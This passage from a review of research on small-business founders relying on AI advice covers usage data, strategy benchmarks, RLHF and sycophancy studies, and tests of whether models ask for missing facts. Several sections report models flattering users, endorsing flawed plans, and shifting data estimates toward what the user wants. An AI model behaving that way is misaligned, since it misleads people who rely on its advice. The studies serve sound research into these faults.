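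In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. People used output unchanged less often as the stakes rose, from 21% of conversations in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. But between the second-highest tier and the highest, substantial reworking fell from 60% to 52%, while asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret this shift as closer scrutiny in their results, but in their conclusion they worry that it could weaken oversight where oversight matters most. We can't tell from the totals which interpretation is right, because a careful owner and a confused one might both ask what a clause means.

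A founder can also lead a conversation and still rely too much on the AI. The café owner chose the goal, named the sum and could have sent the repayment schedule back twice for changes. She could still lose her house, even though a classifier would probably record a consequential task led by a human who reworked the output.

The study's data on friction, meaning anything that slows the user's progress, have the same limitation. About half of all conversations contained friction, and an underspecified request was at least part of the cause in 61% of those, or about 30% of all conversations. That is a high rate of missing context, but it includes only the gaps that caused visible trouble. Leaving out the landlord's clause would cause none, because the plan reads well without it.

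The percentages are rough. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations, found 56% agreement, and reworded the questions until agreement reached 100% on those same ten. Agreement on ten conversations is a weak test of how the questions perform on a quarter of a million others. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* warns in its appendix that a model forced to judge every conversation will do so even when it has little evidence. About a third of the conversations contained no actionable task, yet 98% received a rating for who was in charge.

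### Requests for guidance, and judgement handed over

Two Anthropic studies look directly at people asking what to do. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people sought personal guidance, which the study defines as asking what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Of these requests, 27% were about health, 26% about careers and 11% about personal finance.

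None of the nine subject areas is business. A question such as "Should I open a second café?" might have fallen under careers or finance, or outside the study, so the 6% figure does not measure how often founders ask for strategic guidance.

The study also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 18% of those where the user pushed back. If the same holds in business, a founder who argues for her plan is more likely to be told it is good. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought help elsewhere. Some said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

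In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people handing over judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their measures, "action distortion potential", applies when a user largely delegates actions that depend on her own values. In mild cases she asks for input but keeps authority, in moderate cases she regularly delegates some significant decisions, and in severe cases she outsources many decisions across different areas of life. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe.

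In one group of severe cases, users handed decisions about business planning, medical treatment, money and parenting to the AI, accepted detailed plans and often came back for the next instructions. Sharma and colleagues give no separate figure for business planning or for business owners.

The low rates suggest that extreme dependence is rare, but they are weak evidence about ordinary over-reliance. The café owner, for example, keeps her authority, and the plan serves something she really wants. The study also measures conversations that could give a user false beliefs, but a rater who sees only the transcript can't know about the guarantee either. To find people who had acted against their values, Sharma and colleagues relied on signs such as regret expressed in the same conversation. They found such signs in 0.018% of conversations and call this a likely lower bound. For founders it would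 be a very low one, since the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

### From a record to a finding of over-reliance

Chat logs record the advice a founder received, and surveys can record what she remembers doing with it, but neither normally includes documents that show what she did, such as a signed lease. Accountants' reports of clients who lost money on chatbot advice can give more detail about what happened, but they cover only cases that went wrong and don't count the clients who followed similar advice and did well.

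Usage records can still show how widely founders are exposed to the risk of over-reliance. Many founders ask AI about the law, about half of the AI-using firms in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey use it for planning or analysis, and many of the decisions people bring to Claude are hard to undo. Even a modest rate of over-reliance would therefore affect many firms, though none of these sources gives the rate.

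Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance to learn what they did with it. With founders, the interviewers would also need to read the firm's documents, because an owner who has forgotten her guarantee will sincerely tell them that the plan is going well.

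## Benchmarks and forecasting contests: how well AI models judge strategy

Usage records show what founders ask AI models, but not how good the answers are. Researchers can test their quality by giving a model a strategic problem to answer alone, then comparing its answer with experts' opinions, later events or simulation results. They call a standard test of this kind a benchmark.

### Agreement with the judges

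Early tests relied on expert opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) reported an experiment in which investors preferred an LLM's business plans to founders' own. For each of ten startups that had applied to an accelerator, GPT-3.5 received the founder's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investing experience rated a mix of the two versions without knowing which was which.

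The AI plans scored an average of 0.14 standard deviations higher than the founders' plans, which is a small margin. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI plan would beat about 56% of the founders' plans. The whole gain came from comparisons with startups that the accelerator had rejected, and the AI plans scored no better than those of startups it had accepted.

In a second test, an LLM scored 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores correlated with those of the investors on the judging panel at 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A model that had only learned investors' tastes would pass both tests, even if those tastes were wrong.

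### The Kickstarter contest

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, scored models against events instead. Kickstarter is a website where the public puts money towards proposed products. Each appeal closes on a fixed date, so a forecaster learns within weeks who was right. The contest had five steps:

1. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, each with a goal of at least $10,000. All had launched after the models' training ended, so no model could have read about the results.
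2. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks. The summaries left out the project's name and the money raised so far.
3. Each model read two summaries at a time, wrote an analysis and chose the project that would raise more. Thirty projects make 435 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders, which makes 870 comparisons. The number of wins gave each project its place in the model's ranking.
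4. A group of 346 managers, recruited online, made the same comparisons, three each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects, working on paper and on camera so that they could not use AI.
5. The researchers put all the predictions in a public archive in early November 2025, before anyone knew the results.

They then compared each ranking with the order of the sums actually raised, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n projects it is

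ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a project's predicted place and its actual place. A perfect ranking has a ρ of 1, a fully reversed one has −1, and random guessing averages 0. Suppose the café owner ranks four new products by expected sales, and the top two come out the other way round. Two products are one place off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 means a typical (root-mean-square) error of about six places. A correlation of 0.45 means about nine places, and guessing about twelve.

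| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites with the money raised by the five most successful projects.

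Most of the GPT-5 family came close behind Gemini, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71, while the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models. The managers and the weakest investor did not do significantly better than chance. Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Three investors are also too few to represent investors in general. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, using only AI models, the correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

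The managers could score 85% despite a correlation of only 0.19 because a few projects raised most of the money. The largest raised about $482,000, roughly two-fifths of the top five's total, and the smallest raised $10. Anyone who identified the projects that raised the most did well on the percentage measure, however badly they ranked the rest.

The contest is probably a weak test of Felin's worry that AI steers investors away from the unusual ventures that become very large successes. Several models picked the big winners, but so did a crowd of ordinary managers, so these were probably not ideas that most people would have dismissed.

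Combining forecasts did not help much. Merging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Merging the two strongest models' rankings gave 0.77, too small a gain to be significant, and every larger group did worse than Gemini alone. The human-AI teams were formed by calculation, and neither member saw the other's reasoning, so the result does not cover managers who work with an AI model. Laboratory experiments have studied that kind of collaboration.

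Nobody knew that Gemini was the best model until the fundraising closed. The models' rankings on the two sets of projects had a correlation of only 0.54, so a founder who has to choose a model in advance might well not choose the best one.

The contest's main limit for founders is that it measured how well forecasters judged the same summary, which already listed the risks. The café owner's chatbot also works from a summary, but she writes it herself and leaves out the guarantee. Money raised in a few weeks is also an incomplete measure of a venture's success, as Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde acknowledge.

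### Eight years at a battery company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation in which each decision affects the next. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an old type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new type the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two types.

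Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. Sales of the new one can grow very fast, but only after several years of research spending that earns nothing at first. Spending too much on it too early also fails, because profits from the old battery pay for the research. Players are fired if their sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year or if they lose money three years in a row.

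Teaching notes for the simulation are probably in the models' training text, so Allen and McDonald disguised it by renaming the company "EnergyCo" and inventing names for the batteries. When they asked six models how to win the simulation, four could explain it under its real name, but none could under the false name.

The study tested 34 models and scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. On each measure the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, and the overall score was the average of the three. The study compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students, made between 2018 and 2025.

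Scores rose with each generation until the first half of 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a few others beat the students' average. Scores then fell, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all scored below the students. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits but spent their research money on the old battery and had little to sell when its market shrank. In one run, GPT-5 cut all research on the new battery because of its "long lead times".

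The decline depends partly on the rules. Some low scorers had been fired early, which ended their revenue. When Allen and McDonald turned firing off, GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model they tried, came first. The winner under the standard rules, o3-mini, did noticeably worse. Much of its earlier success had come from cautious pricing that kept it employed. Most of the other recent models still had high profits but little revenue from the new battery.

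The instructions may also have affected the scores. The standard prompt asked for the year's decisions without saying what to maximise, and two of the three measures reward growth, so a model that aimed for profit would score badly even if it did so well. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to build up revenue from the new battery while keeping the old business profitable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so the vague goal was not their main problem. With this instruction, o3-mini did much worse because it overspent on the new battery and was fired. A founder who asks for a five-year plan without saying whether she wants profit, growth or shorter hours also leaves the model to choose the goal.

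The students are a rough baseline. They played in their own time, during a course on innovation that probably led them to expect a new technology to overtake an old one. But the decline from one model to the next does not depend on the comparison with students.

Allen and McDonald ran their newest models in December 2025. The project's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same "recent regression" among the latest models.

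### One model as the whole board

A founder who asks a chatbot to act as a board of directors gets several opinions from one model. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar setup. In each of 13 scenarios, a model acts as chief executive of an invented company and has to move money between its divisions. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give conflicting advice, and each has information the others lack. The same model plays all four advisers and then makes the decision.

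Only five of the 65 plans from five models broke the rules on where money could go. The most common fault, found in 21 plans, was moving too little money for the company's situation. Thirteen plans sent money to the wrong divisions.

Some plans were too bold. In one scenario the company had about eight months' cash left. The marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of the budget to a growing division, but the finance chief warned that a large shift could trigger a review by the company's lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% and scored 54 out of 100, while GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. A model can therefore write out four points of view and still base its decision on one of them.

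This is weak evidence about the models that founders use now. All five models tested were small or old, each tried every scenario only once, and no people took the test. Dai and colleagues also decided in advance how much change each situation called for, so "too timid" means more timid than they thought right. Still, the fault resembles the later models' preference for the old battery, and it appeared in different models on a different task.

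### Simulated firms and the models of late 2026

Several research groups have since built tests in which AI agents run a simulated business. Agents are models that take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain, trading with one another for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. This ranking doesn't show how either model compares with an experienced manager, which would be more useful for a founder to know.

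Other tests run for longer. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which is separate from the test by Dai and colleagues, gives an agent a startup to manage for 500 simulated days. A mistake may show up only much later, when customers leave. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) covers a year of running several online shops and uses data from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine agent designs on four underlying models and found that none was reliable across the full range of tasks, from answering questions to making decisions over time.

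*Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off that all such tests face. Real markets have hidden facts and no single right course of action, but the simulations that are easiest to score leave out much of what makes business hard. These tests also measure how well an agent runs a firm, not how well it helps a founder run one.

The Kickstarter contest and the battery simulation used no model newer than December 2025. Today's models are much stronger on most tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether models that do better on tests are also better at strategy. In the Kickstarter contest, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, also tended to forecast better, although those scores accounted for only about a third of the differences between models. In the battery simulation, strategy scores rose along with scores on a graduate-level science test for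 several generations, then fell while the science scores kept rising.

### Finding an analogy and checking that it fits

An adviser can suggest a new idea by borrowing it from another trade, as the coffee subscription borrows from gyms. But a gym profits from members who stay at home, while a coffee subscriber may turn up every morning, and every cup costs money to make.

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) separates finding an analogy from checking that it fits. In the experiment, 199 business students and eight LLMs read two stories and then tried to solve a business problem. One story, about treating a tumour with radiation, contains an idea that solves a problem about a factory: splitting a force into parts that meet at the target. The other story, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons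 only from the cases that survived, and helps with a problem about staff. Each story is useless for the other problem. Some participants were given a hint that one of the stories might help.

With the hint, 9% of the students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the staff problem. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, solved 60–80%. The students found only 20–40% of the analogies that fitted, while the models found nearly 100%. However, 70–75% of the analogies the students used were right. Without the hint, the models' analogies were generally right less often than the students', but with it the reasoning models came close to the students' level.

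None of the eight models is current, and two puzzles are a narrow sample of business problems. Even so, the effect of the hint suggests that a founder may get better comparisons by asking for them outright. She would still have to check each one, which for the coffee subscription means working out how often subscribers would come in.

### Why one model can win one test and fail another

Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast the Kickstarter results better than any other model, but it ran the battery company worse than the average MBA student. GPT-5 also did well at the forecasting and badly at running the company. A model can be good at one and bad at the other because strategy involves many different skills, as *Mean Articulation Machines* also argues.

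In the Kickstarter contest, the model chose from options it was given. Each choice was independent of the others, and a wrong answer affected only one of the 870 comparisons. The outcome also depended on what the public likes to buy, which a great deal of training text covers.

In the battery company game, a decision in the second year limits what the player can do in the fifth, and one very bad forecast ends the game, so errors build up. If a plan needed eight separate judgements to all be correct, and each had the 79% chance that Gemini had of putting two projects in the right order, the plan would work about 15% of the time. Most real plans can survive some wrong judgements, but accuracy that looks impressive on single choices can still be too low for a long series of them.

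Neither test measures the separate skill of finding an option that nobody has listed. The analogy experiment comes closer to measuring it, but the useful story was one of two that participants had just read.

The café owner could reasonably ask a model to rank five possible sites if she described each one fairly and at similar length. She should be more careful about asking it how to divide the next five years' profits between the old café and a new venture, because several models favoured the existing business and other tests found a bias towards fashionable strategies. None of these scores measures whether a model would ask about her guarantee. In the Kickstarter contest and the battery simulation, the researchers supplied the facts, so the models never had to work out which ones were missing.

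## Tests of whether AI models fit advice to the firm, disagree and ask for missing facts

A model that ranks five shop sites well may still be a poor adviser to the café owner. It might give her the same advice it gives everybody, go along with a bad plan because it is hers, or write the repayment schedule without asking how long her lease runs. Researchers have tested models for each of these faults, but have rarely designed the tests for small firms.

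### The same strategy for every firm

In March 2026 the management researchers Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published a test of whether LLMs change their strategic advice to suit the company. Rogelberg (2026) describes it in the Fortune article *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The researchers ran about 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each simulation, they described a tension inside a company and asked the model to choose between two answers, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to help them.

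All seven models usually clustered on the same side, tending to favour the long term and helping ("augmenting") workers. Their choices should have varied from case to case if they had weighed the details. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change the preference. The researchers call this "trendslop", which Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, defines as a preference for buzzy ideas over reasoned solutions. They attribute it to the training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" outdated.

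Clustering alone doesn't prove that the advice is bad, though. Suppose that 70% of firms facing some choice do better by thinking long term, and that an adviser knows nothing else about the firm. If she always recommends the long term, she will be right 70% of the time. If she varies her answers at random to match the 70–30 split, she will be right only 58% of the time. Giving the same answer every time can therefore be the best policy when the adviser knows little about the firm. It becomes a fault when the description includes a fact that should reverse the answer and the adviser doesn't change it. Levina writes that the models chose the same strategies regardless of context. The cleanest test would use pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact and count how often the recommendation changes.

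The forced choice may also overstate the problem. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. That spoils an experiment, but it can be sensible advice for a real firm. A model's preference between two phrases may be a poor guide to how it allocates a budget. In Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, GPT-5 cut research on the new battery because the payoff was too far away, which does not suggest a bias towards the long term.

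Even so, if the café owner asks whether to sell cheap lunches or a "premium experience", she should not treat the answer as strong evidence about her own street. Some of the Kenyan business owners acted on generic advice, so the problem also affects real firms. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina still think LLMs are useful for listing alternatives and pointing out blind spots. That seems right, since a list of ten reasons why cheap lunches fail is useful if it includes even one that she had missed.

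### How training on approval produces agreement

After an LLM has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly. The developers then train the LLM to give answers that score highly.

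Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this procedure makes a model more inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of answer y to prompt x from π₀ to

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where r is the reward model's score, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training of this kind reweights answers that the model could already give.

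Suppose the café owner asks, "My plan for the second café is sound, isn't it?", and before RLHF 40% of the model's answers endorse the plan and 60% raise a doubt. If every endorsement scores one point more than every doubt, the share of endorsements rises to 64% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 2. If doubts score one point more, the share falls to 20% at β = 1. The same procedure can therefore reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher. Real scores vary within each group, and at high β a few endorsements with exceptionally high scores can raise the share of endorsements even if endorsements score lower on average.

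The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the plan before training. If only 2% of the original answers had endorsed it, the one-point bonus at β = 1 would have raised the share to just 5%. Training shifts a model most where its original answers were divided. This makes strategic advice more vulnerable than factual answers, because a model is less likely to have a settled answer about opening a second café than about the boiling point of water.

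Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

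Corrections therefore won on most questions. But these questions had an answer key, so a careful rater could check the responses. I expect raters to rely on tone more often when they judge advice about the second café, because nobody can look up whether it is a good idea. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person shares the mistake. A founder who clicks thumbs-up on praise for her own plan is in that position.

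### Advice that takes the asker's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models told people they had acted well. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

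These counts cover only explicit approval. The café owner's fundraising plan contains none, because she never asked whether to open a second café. But Cheng and colleagues point out that a reply can work as approval if it is full of suggestions and doesn't object to how the user framed the matter. A repayment schedule, for example, can imply that opening the second café is a sound decision.

They then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which most people would blame the main character, followed by an AI reply that either took that character's side or did not. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, participants who got the sycophantic version rated themselves (or the character) about two points more in the right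 in the reading experiment and one point more in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5 points and 0.5 points. They rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were readier to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in Science under the same title has three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, and reports a gap of 49% between models and people.

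Two criticisms apply to the counts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) notes that models and people differ in their moral judgements anyway, so a gap between them may not come from a tendency to please the user. Telling the same story from the other party's side would help to separate these explanations, because a sycophantic model would switch sides, while a lenient one would excuse both parties. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that researchers label replies sycophantic without studying how people perceive them.

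The experiments provide stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two chatbots at random, and the effect on a user is the same whatever made the model agree. But participants discussed personal quarrels, not business strategy, and reported what they intended to do without acting on it. Among founders' decisions, those about business disputes are the most similar. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If the café owner complains about her landlord to such a chatbot, the conversation may never cover the possibility that the landlord will end her lease.

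It is hard to say whether the problem has shrunk since. Anthropic's figure for Claude's guidance conversations in 2026 is 9%, far below 51%, but Anthropic used ordinary conversations and a different definition.

### The same data with a wish attached

A founder can also say what she would like to be true without arguing for it. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether that alone changes how a model interprets evidence. They invented five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others, and made the mergers raise prices by an average of 4.17% across all departments by the end of the period. The effect was hard to find because it arrived gradually and in only three of the six departments.

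Allen and Peterson gave this dataset to 14 models with one of three requests. The neutral request asked the model to determine the merger's effect on prices. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices", and told the model to use the data to do so. Most models answered each version 30 times. They then repeated the test with the hospitals renamed as shops and the prices as revenue, for 2,160 answers in all.

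They measured how far a model gave way by the share of its neutral estimate that vanished when the user wanted no effect:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

A model's compliance is 0.75 if it estimates a 4% rise when asked neutrally and a 1% rise under pressure, and 0 if its estimate doesn't change.

The models that were most accurate on the neutral request often shifted their estimates most toward what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted no effect, and newer models tended to be both more accurate and more easily swayed. The shop version showed the same pattern. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can recognise several defensible ways to analyse the data, and infer what the user hopes for, can more easily choose the one that gives the result the user wants.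 However, 14 models from four companies are too few to establish this.

"Use the data to show this effect" could be read as an instruction to write a one-sided case, which the models followed. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful analyst may present findings kindly but should not change the estimates. I find this convincing when the user will rely on the number, but less convincing as evidence about how models respond to milder hints.

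The café owner's request is one-sided. "Write a plan for raising £80,000" calls for a case in favour, as does "Show the bank that the second café can cover the repayments". These results suggest that she would get a less biased figure with "Work out whether the second café can cover the repayments", which takes no more effort to write. They also suggest that she would still need this wording if she bought the model with the best test scores.

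### Caution that disappears when somebody asks what to do

Businesses often mistake correlation for causation. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models warn about this, using six cases about companies adopting AI. Each case includes a statistic that seems to show causation but doesn't prove it. In one, firms that adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they might also have differed from other firms in size and industry.

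Okumura gave each of four models every case ten times in an academic version and ten times in a practical one, for a total of 480 replies. The academic version included an instruction to examine the data logically "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical version included the same figures and a request for advice on a management decision. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific rival explanation, such as a difference between the firms or reverse causation. In a separate run of the practical version, Okumura followed each reply with a one-sentence request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships.

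| Model | Cautious when asked academically | Cautious when asked for practical advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious practical replies came from a single case, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In that case, 34 of 40 replies named a rival explanation. In the other five cases, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 replies named a rival explanation. Okumura noticed this split only after seeing the results, and it rests on one case, but the difference is very large.

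The academic figures show only that the models can name the problem, because the request practically told them to discuss cause and effect, and the follow-up sentence did so again. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every reply, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 of its grades by hand, agreeing with 90% of them. Okumura also capped most replies at about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), which may have cut some caveats. These limitations do little to explain a rate as low as one in 200.

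Suppose the café's takings rose after it started opening on Sundays, the same month an office block next door filled up. If the owner asks how to present Sunday opening in her loan application, a model will probably write a good paragraph about it. But if she asks whether Sunday opening caused the rise, the model will probably tell her to consider what else changed that month. She gets the warning only if she already suspects the problem, so it doesn't help her find an unknown unknown.

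### Questions with something missing

So far the user had supplied all or most of the relevant facts. The café owner left some out, and the best thing a model could do for her is ask for them.

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) tested five models on questions from which the researchers had removed the subject, as if the café owner had asked "When does it run out?" without mentioning a lease. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time (32% to 36% across models), and answered the rest of the time. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. It got only the complete version right in 97 of these cases, and only the incomplete version right in 20.

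This test is easy in one respect, because the gap is visible in the request. By contrast, "Write a plan for raising £80,000" reads as complete even if the model needs more facts. A model that fails to flag two out of three visible gaps seems unlikely to do better with invisible ones, though the test can't show whether that is true.

The models may well detect more than they ask about. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that LLMs recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. Telling them to ask does not help much. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers therefore trained a model to ask.

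*LHAW* (2026) examined the questions that agents asked a simulated user during long tasks with missing details. The most common flaw was combining several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, doing so in 31% of such runs. Across all models, the share of runs in which the agent asked for too little rose from 26% to 48% when it failed the task.

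A model that asks more questions therefore doesn't necessarily ask better ones. The wording matters a great deal for unknown unknowns. "Is there anything else I should know?" is nearly useless to the café owner, because she would already have mentioned the guarantee if she had known that it mattered. A direct question about guarantees is easier to answer, because she only has to remember the guarantee and doesn't need to know that it matters.

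Models also guess at facts that they themselves lack. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the five models answered 98% of the complete questions, but they got 29% of the clear general ones wrong and did even worse on specialist questions. If a model hasn't learned the sales-tax threshold, it will probably still give the café owner a figure when she asks. The lease is a different problem, because a model can write a fluent fundraising plan without facing any question it can't answer.

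### Interviewing a client

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal advice, comes closest to a founder's consultation. Its 25 legal experts took 461 real court cases from China and the United States and wrote two versions of the facts in each: the client's own account, in everyday language and often mistaken, and the court's findings. A second AI model played the client, using only the client's account. The model being tested could ask up to ten rounds of questions before writing a memo of legal analysis, and a panel of three AI models scored the result against the experts' lists.

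Those lists included about seven questions per case that a competent lawyer would ask. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 58% on them, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36%. These scores measure recall, as in the example of the café owner's warnings. The test was fairly generous because the experts had made sure that a lawyer could discover or infer the truth from the client's undisputed facts, while a real founder may have forgotten what she signed. But the models could not ask to see a document, which is how a solicitor would find the landlord's clause.

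A model could also collect the facts and still go wrong. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 recorded 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claim, yet its memo dealt with none of the legal points on the experts' list. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, and did not first check whether the client had any right to the bonus. Zhang and colleagues count this as a subtle kind of sycophancy, because the model uses real legal knowledge to support a story it never examined. The café plan likewise rests on an untested assumption.

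They also made the simulated client cooperative, dependent (friendly, but unsure what matters and quick to defer), withdrawn or adversarial. The models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients, who most needed guidance, while an adversarial client who challenged the lawyer lowered their performance much less. A first-time founder who trusts the chatbot and waits for it to lead is close to the dependent type. She might get better advice by arguing, as long as the model doesn't give in.

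### A medical chatbot with and without its users

Apart from the experiments on personal quarrels, these tests used a fixed prompt or another AI model instead of a human user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited human participants for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used their normal methods at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

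Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time, while their users did so at most 44% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only some of the information needed. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, whether or not the model had asked. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's responses. These participants had the whole scenario in front of them, whereas the café owner would have to remember the guarantee she signed three years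 ago.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The larger drop came between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, but under 35% of the users' final answers included one. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the user's answer. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in the users' final lists, 39% were right, so the users had hardly sorted the good suggestions from the bad.

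The three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better with a partial description. People with a real illness, or a real £80,000 at stake, might also try harder than paid participants given a fictional illness. But the study does give a reason to distrust tests with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the scores rose and correlated only weakly with those of real people. Zhang and colleagues' simulated clients may likewise be easier to interview than a real café owner.

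If founders behave like these participants, the owner would be about as likely to miss the warning about the guarantee as to act on it, even if a model gave her one.

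## Laboratory experiments: how far people follow AI advice

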